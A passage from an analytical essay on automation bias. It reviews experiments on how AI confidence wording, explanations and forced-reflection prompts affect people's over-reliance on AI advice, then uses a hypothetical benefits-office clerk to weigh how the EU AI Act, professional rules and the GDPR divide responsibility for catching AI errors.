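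In an earlier quasi-experiment, reported in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories with an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Some went through a trust calibration step, but the study gave them no material to help them judge whether they were trusting the AI too much. They were no more accurate than the physicians who did not go through the step, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

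### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot's answer can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one of these three groups, half the answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half expressed it impersonally, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third group saw answers that expressed no doubt.

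People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expression of doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

This improvement is surprising because the researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so an answer that expressed doubt was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't. The doubt therefore worked much like a general warning. The conditions suited a warning because the AI was wrong half the time and participants could look up any answer they doubted. That option probably mattered, since even wording that matched the model's confidence did not improve users' own answers in the simulation by Steyvers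 and colleagues.

Adding expressions of doubt at random would mostly waste users' time if the AI were more accurate. If an AI answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and a random half of its answers included an expression of doubt, about 45 of those 50 answers would be right.

Small changes in an AI's wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only the large differences are informative. Even so, making a chatbot sound decisive may remove most of the checking its users would otherwise do.

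### When the signal is wrong

Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models expressed confidence and doubt that corresponded poorly to how often they were right. In an invented example of the possible effect, an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a user has time to check 30, with an 80% chance of catching the error in each wrong answer checked. The user checks the 30 answers that a confidence signal marks as doubtful.

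| Signal | Errors among the 30 answers checked | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, answers checked at random | 6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Marks most of the errors | 16 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Marks answers at random | 6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Marks few of the errors | 3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

A random signal does no harm here, because the user makes 30 checks either way. A signal that shows high confidence for most of the errors is worse than no signal, because it leads the user to check elsewhere.

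A confidence signal can also rank answers correctly by how likely they are to be right but show percentages that are too high. Suppose it shows 99% beside answers that are almost always right and 90% beside answers that are right only half the time. A user can still tell which group to check first. But if an error costs 1,000 pounds and a check catches 80% of errors, a user who believes the 90% will pay at most 80 pounds for a check that is worth 400. Developers can correct the percentages by comparing them with how often the answers are right, but this won't fix a signal that is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

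Users may become complacent about even a good signal, because it is another automated aid. Someone who checks only the answers with a red light will miss an error with a green light, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag. To guard against this, the Qazi trial kept the standard safety warnings on the screen beside green lights, though users may stop noticing the warnings.

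### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may expose a mistake if the reasons are poor, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

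The review treated automation bias and complacency as the same thing, so it can't show whether explanations affect them differently. It also included only journal articles, although researchers publish much of their work on AI advice in conference proceedings. But the results of one of the best-known conference papers are consistent with the review's.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining an AI's advice helped people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer LSAT questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

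This didn't help because when a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements. Someone who becomes more willing to accept the AI's answer, regardless of whether it is right, will therefore gain as many correct answers on average as they lose.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that many explanations fail because they do not make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze alone takes a lot of effort, but if the AI highlights its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it passes through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy. Participants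 also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer.

In the earlier example of the checking rule, a check was worth at most 16 pounds when the advice was wrong 2% of the time. An explanation that cuts the cost of the check from 40 pounds to 5 would make it worth doing. A legal chatbot, for example, might lower the cost by linking each claim to the paragraph of the judgment that supports it. But an explanation can also make errors harder to catch. If the chatbot gives three plausible reasons for a wrong claim, a lawyer who reads only those reasons may feel that she has checked it, even though she has looked at no independent evidence.

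Most advice is harder to check than a maze solution. A path drawn through a wall is plainly wrong, but the explanation for a mistaken diagnosis may be true in every sentence and still omit an important symptom. The maze studies therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not that the explanations in today's products do.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single explanation can both help and harm. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. As in earlier studies, some participants saw which features had influenced each recommendation, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers examined how often participants abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which Schemmer and colleagues would call overreliance.

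Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with less overreliance, but it also led people to consider the AI more competent and to attribute more responsibility for the decision to it, and both of these were associated with more overreliance. They found no comparable effects on how often people accepted advice that corrected their own mistakes.

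These opposing effects could explain why some experiments find no overall benefit from explanations. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and simply measured how transparent and competent people considered the AI, and who they thought was responsible. Other differences between participants could therefore account for some of the links. A follow-up could give everyone explanations and remind a random half that the decision is theirs. If the reminder reduced overreliance, that would be better evidence that a shift in responsibility causes some of it.

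### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom think carefully about each explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers compared ordinary explanations with three designs that forced people to think. In these designs, participants had to answer before they saw the advice, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

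These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Outside the laboratory, users can often switch off a feature they dislike or choose another product. If a design prevents a third of the errors that users would otherwise accept, but half of users switch it off, it will prevent only about a sixth, and fewer if the users who switch it off are the ones who accept the most errors.

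The benefit was also larger, on average, for people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already more likely to reject a wrong answer. Cognitive forcing may therefore do least for the people who most need help, perhaps because making someone wait doesn't ensure that they use the time to think.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, raise another objection. Someone who answers before seeing the AI's recommendation still has to make sense of an analysis they took no part in, and may be anchored on their own answer. The radiologists who answered first in the study by Fogliato and colleagues did seem too reluctant to change their minds. Holmberg and colleagues discuss systems that give evidence for and against several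 possibilities without recommending any, or that only ask the user questions. They present no experiment, and a system without recommendations would also lose much of the benefit of AI advice when the AI is more accurate than the user.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they carry out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice its mistakes. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

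After a first look, one group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers used it to judge who had noticed the error.

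Overreliance was lowest among people who answered the question about assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if question, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts (underreliance), but the differences between groups on this measure were not significant. Answering both kinds of question had no clear advantage over answering one, though people rated the combination as more helpful than either alone.

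The questions about assumptions did not noticeably add to the work. Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people found these questions less demanding than the combination. Many examined more steps than they had to. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question. One participant complained that the what-if question was "more mental work than I expected".

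Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with the control group. Their accuracy results also appear contradictory. The assumptions group had the highest unadjusted accuracy of the four groups, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, it had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). The model reverses the order of all the groups. It also estimates that feedback was more accurate on the flawed drafts, whereas the unadjusted results show the opposite. If the model was actually predicting inaccurate feedback, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Unless that is confirmed, the experiment is better evidence for choosing one question over the other than for asking a question at all.

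The result may also depend on where the errors were. The researchers put every error in the plan, and the questions made people return to the plan. If an AI wrote a sound plan and then carried it out badly, the same questions might draw attention away from the mistake.

### Repeated use

All these results come from people who used the designs only briefly. The physicians in Qazi's second trial had a single session of about 75 minutes, and Ghosh's participants took about an hour. Neither study shows what happens when someone sees the same light or answers the same question hundreds of times.

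Forced questions seem especially likely to lose their effect because they rarely uncover an error. If an AI gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and a question follows every answer, 95 of the questions will be about correct answers, and users may soon start typing the same reply to all of them. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, where experienced users approved all actions automatically more often than new users did. That may have been sensible, but it shows that people often abandon a repeated step when they can.

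Asking a question only when a confidence signal marks an answer as doubtful might slow this down. Suppose the signal marks 20 of the 100 answers, and 4 of the 5 errors are among them. One question in five would then concern a wrong answer, instead of one in 20. If each question takes 30 seconds, the user would also spend 10 minutes on questions instead of 50. But the fifth error would appear without a question, and the user might be less likely to check it than if there had been no system.

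Some designs might instead have effects that grow with use. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which explanations that left out part of the AI's reasoning, or compared its choice with a plausible alternative, sometimes helped people learn without making them less accurate at the time. Someone who learns to recognise an AI's typical mistakes may no longer need the prompt.

To test this, an employer could randomly assign staff to work with or without a prompt for several months, planting known errors in the AI's work throughout, and then remove the prompt for half of those who had used it. If these people still caught more errors than staff who never had the prompt, they would have learned something lasting. If they caught fewer, they would have come to rely on the prompt to know when to check.

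## Who is responsible for making users aware of the risk

Users rarely decide whether they get a prompt, a confidence signal or enough time to check. Responsibility for the risk could fall on the user, the employer, the developer or the state, and a hypothetical case helps to compare these options. A clerk in a benefits office handles 200 applications a day, each with an AI score that indicates whether to pay or refuse. She needs two minutes per file to open it, look at the score and record a decision. That leaves 20 minutes of her 420-minute day, enough to read two files properly at ten minutes each. The AI is wrong about 10 of the 200 applications, and she catches 80% of the errors in files she reads properly.

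### Four answers to one case

The argument for leaving it to the clerk is that she is the last person to see each file before the decision takes effect. Skitka and colleagues also found that people took more care when they were held accountable for accuracy. But if she picks two files a day at random, she will catch an average of one error every 12 or 13 working days, during which the AI makes about 125. Greater awareness might help her choose better files, but even if she knew which ten were wrong each day, she would have time to correct only 1.6 of them on average. The most useful thing she can do is tell her manager that nobody is reviewing the files.

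The employer sets the number of files, chooses the system and keeps the savings. Training alone would still leave the clerk with time to read only two files. Having staff read all 200 would take nearly five more clerks, which could easily cost more than the AI saves. A cheaper option is to read only the files where an error would do the most harm. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 30 applications, 5 of them wrongly, and a wrongful refusal leaves someone unable to pay their rent. Reading those 30 would take about two-thirds of another clerk's day and catch 4 of the 5 errors.

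Developers usually know more than their customers about where a system fails, and they can change the screen for every office at once. If a signal marked 20 files a day as doubtful, and those files contained 6 of the 10 errors, a clerk with time to read two of them a day would catch about one error every two days. If her employer also gave her time to read all 20, she would catch nearly five a day. A developer could also reduce her reading time by showing the document behind each score, but it can't control how many files the office gives her.

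The state has a reason to intervene because applicants bear the loss from a wrongful refusal and have no say in how the office buys or uses the system. A developer or employer that pays for better checks may also lose business to competitors that don't, unless the law requires the same of everyone. How much a law helps depends on what it requires. If the office only had to tell the clerk about automation bias, she would still have time to check only two files. If it had to plant known errors and count how many she caught, it would discover that she caught fewer than one in 100.

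In this case the employer is the most responsible, because it can change the workload and can refuse to buy a system that doesn't help users check its advice.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The provision applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring, asylum and public services. The clerk's system would therefore probably count as high-risk.

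Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Paragraph 4(b), as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the system to be provided in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Paragraph 4 also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system.

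The duty to enable awareness applies to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes of the bias. They consider this reading plausible, though the text does not state it.

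Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to show that overseers are aware of the bias or that they catch more errors, and it sets no minimum time per file. The requirement that two people separately verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and other laws can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 places no duty on the clerk and doesn't cover someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a tax threshold.

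Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement would mean nothing if providers never had to find out whether their measures worked. They therefore reject the interpretation that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough, though they see a considerable risk that providers will adopt it.

The Act offers one way to limit the clerk's workload. Article 14 allows a provider to specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions capped each reviewer at 35 files a day, the number the clerk could read and process at 12 minutes each, it seems the office would have to comply. But a provider that sells its system as a way to save staff time has little reason to set such a cap. Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources,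 according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

### Problems with a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty does not match the causes of the bias. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task and the working environment, which are largely up to the deployer. Some remedies, such as a lighter workload, would reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

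Awareness is also hard to prove. Courts establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but one wrong decision rarely shows that someone was biased. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at what overseers were told about the bias and check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention. The clerk's records would show a decision about every two minutes, which is good evidence that she did not read the files, but not that she was unaware of the risk. She may know that she is approving files unread, in which case the duty to make her aware has been met without helping the applicants.

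A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from research on hiring, in which a provider treats a system as unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer considers the selection fair and accepts it. She has missed an error under the provider's rule, but she may have been right, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. With so few candidates, selecting one more woman would also have removed the gap.

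Another criticism is that the Act relies on human judgement to correct AI while acknowledging that this judgement is fallible. This can still be reasonable, because two fallible checks can be better than one if they fail in different cases. Hospitals, for example, use second readers who also make mistakes. But someone with automation bias tends to fail in the same cases as the AI, and the only remedy the Act names for this is awareness, which has had weak and mixed effects in trials.

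The Act also mentions only over-reliance on AI, not algorithm aversion, so a provider could try to comply by making overseers suspicious of all AI advice. The deployer would then bear the losses when overseers rejected good advice, and some applicants would lose a benefit that the AI had correctly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. That preference may be defensible for some decisions, but an applicant who wrongly loses a benefit is harmed whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

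Article 6(3) creates a further gap by exempting some systems used for sensitive purposes from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk. A system may qualify, for instance, because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers themselves decide whether a system qualifies before it goes on sale. If users defer to an exempt system anyway, it will influence decisions more than the provider claimed, but Article 14 will not apply.

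Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people and AI interact, including all the relevant biases, and hold both providers and deployers responsible. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every system. A checklist would cost less, but an office could complete one without finding out how many errors its staff miss.

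### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It delayed the application of Article 14, partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission's updated text marks no change to the article's wording.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | When it applies |
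|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

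As of October 2026, the rule on automation bias does not yet apply to anyone. When the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The clerk's office could therefore have until that date, while a bank that bought a credit-scoring system in 2027 might never have to comply if the system's design did not change.

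For regulated products, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU product law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers, so it is not yet clear exactly what makers of AI for reading scans will have to do about automation bias.

The duty on AI literacy in Article 4 is broader and already applies. The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Under the original wording, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee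 any particular level in any individual. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the stricter version did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the amended duty in *AI literacy*. The duty covers organisations of any size, including those that use only general chatbots, and extends to contractors who use AI on their behalf. Organisations do not need standardised training, outside certificates or an AI officer, but they should consider the risks of each system in the setting where they use it. A general video about chatbots would therefore be a poor way for the benefits office to comply. A course on where its scoring system goes wrong would fit the guidance much better, though it would not give the clerk time to use what she had learned.

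The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an employer's duty of care, especially if harm results, and recommends keeping records of what staff were taught. The warning gives employers some reason to go beyond the minimum. But attendance records are much easier to produce than evidence that staff catch errors, so employers may collect only attendance records.

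### How the legal profession divides responsibility

Professional rules for lawyers place responsibility first on the lawyer who uses the AI tool. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do. How much of the output they must verify depends on the tool and the task. Managers must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

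In June 2025, High Court judges in London placed more responsibility on managers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, one of the cases about invented citations, they concluded that guidance alone was not enough to prevent misuse of AI. They called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers meet their duties, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

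These rules avoid much of the problem of proof in Article 14. A court does not have to establish whether a lawyer was aware of automation bias, because it can check whether the case she cited exists. The lawyer can also usually refuse to file a document that she hasn't read. The clerk has less freedom, and an applicant may never learn that the AI's score was wrong. A duty on the individual works best when she controls her own time and someone else can easily find her mistakes. Neither the opinion nor the judgment places any duty on the companies that make the chatbots.

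### The nearest person takes the blame

If an applicant loses her home after a wrongful refusal, the clerk's name will be on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish examined, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, the nearest human operators protected the technological system by taking much of the blame for failures they had limited control over.

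Awareness measures can make this worse. The office's training records would show that the clerk knew about automation bias, but not that she had time for only two files a day. A warning can therefore move the blame to her even if it prevents no errors. This does not excuse everyone who signs something unread. The Louisiana lawyer who filed Claude's corrections without reviewing them, for example, seems to have been free to check them first.

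Many government policies permit officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. They make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposes that, before an algorithm goes into use, the agency should have to justify using it at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review both.

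Green's proposal would expose the problem in the benefits office before any applicant was harmed, because a short trial with planted errors would show that the clerk catches almost none of them. But his view of human oversight may be too pessimistic for some other work. The advanced radiology residents rejected most of the misleading estimates they saw, and AI-supported screening in Sweden found more cancers with radiologists still involved. Also, if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it would assist, requiring evidence in advance would leave applicants living with the clerks' mistakes while the agency ran its tests.

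The main reply to Green and Elish is that someone must still be responsible so that people can contest decisions. An applicant who is refused needs an official with the authority to change the result, who will listen to her reasons and look at new evidence. EU data protection law has a similar aim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from making important decisions about people by automated means alone, with exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and cases where the person consents.

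A signature alone may not satisfy this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice focused on whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The benefits office may be making such decisions in the 198 files a day that the clerk does not read.

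The need for appeals does not justify asking the clerk to sign 200 files. The office could appoint a different official to hear appeals, with an hour for each and the power to overrule the score. Unlike the clerk, that official would hear from applicants, who can point to what the AI got wrong. But some people who are wrongly refused will not appeal, perhaps because they are ill or assume that the computer was right. If only two of the five people wrongly refused that day appealed, the other three would still depend on someone having had time to read their files.
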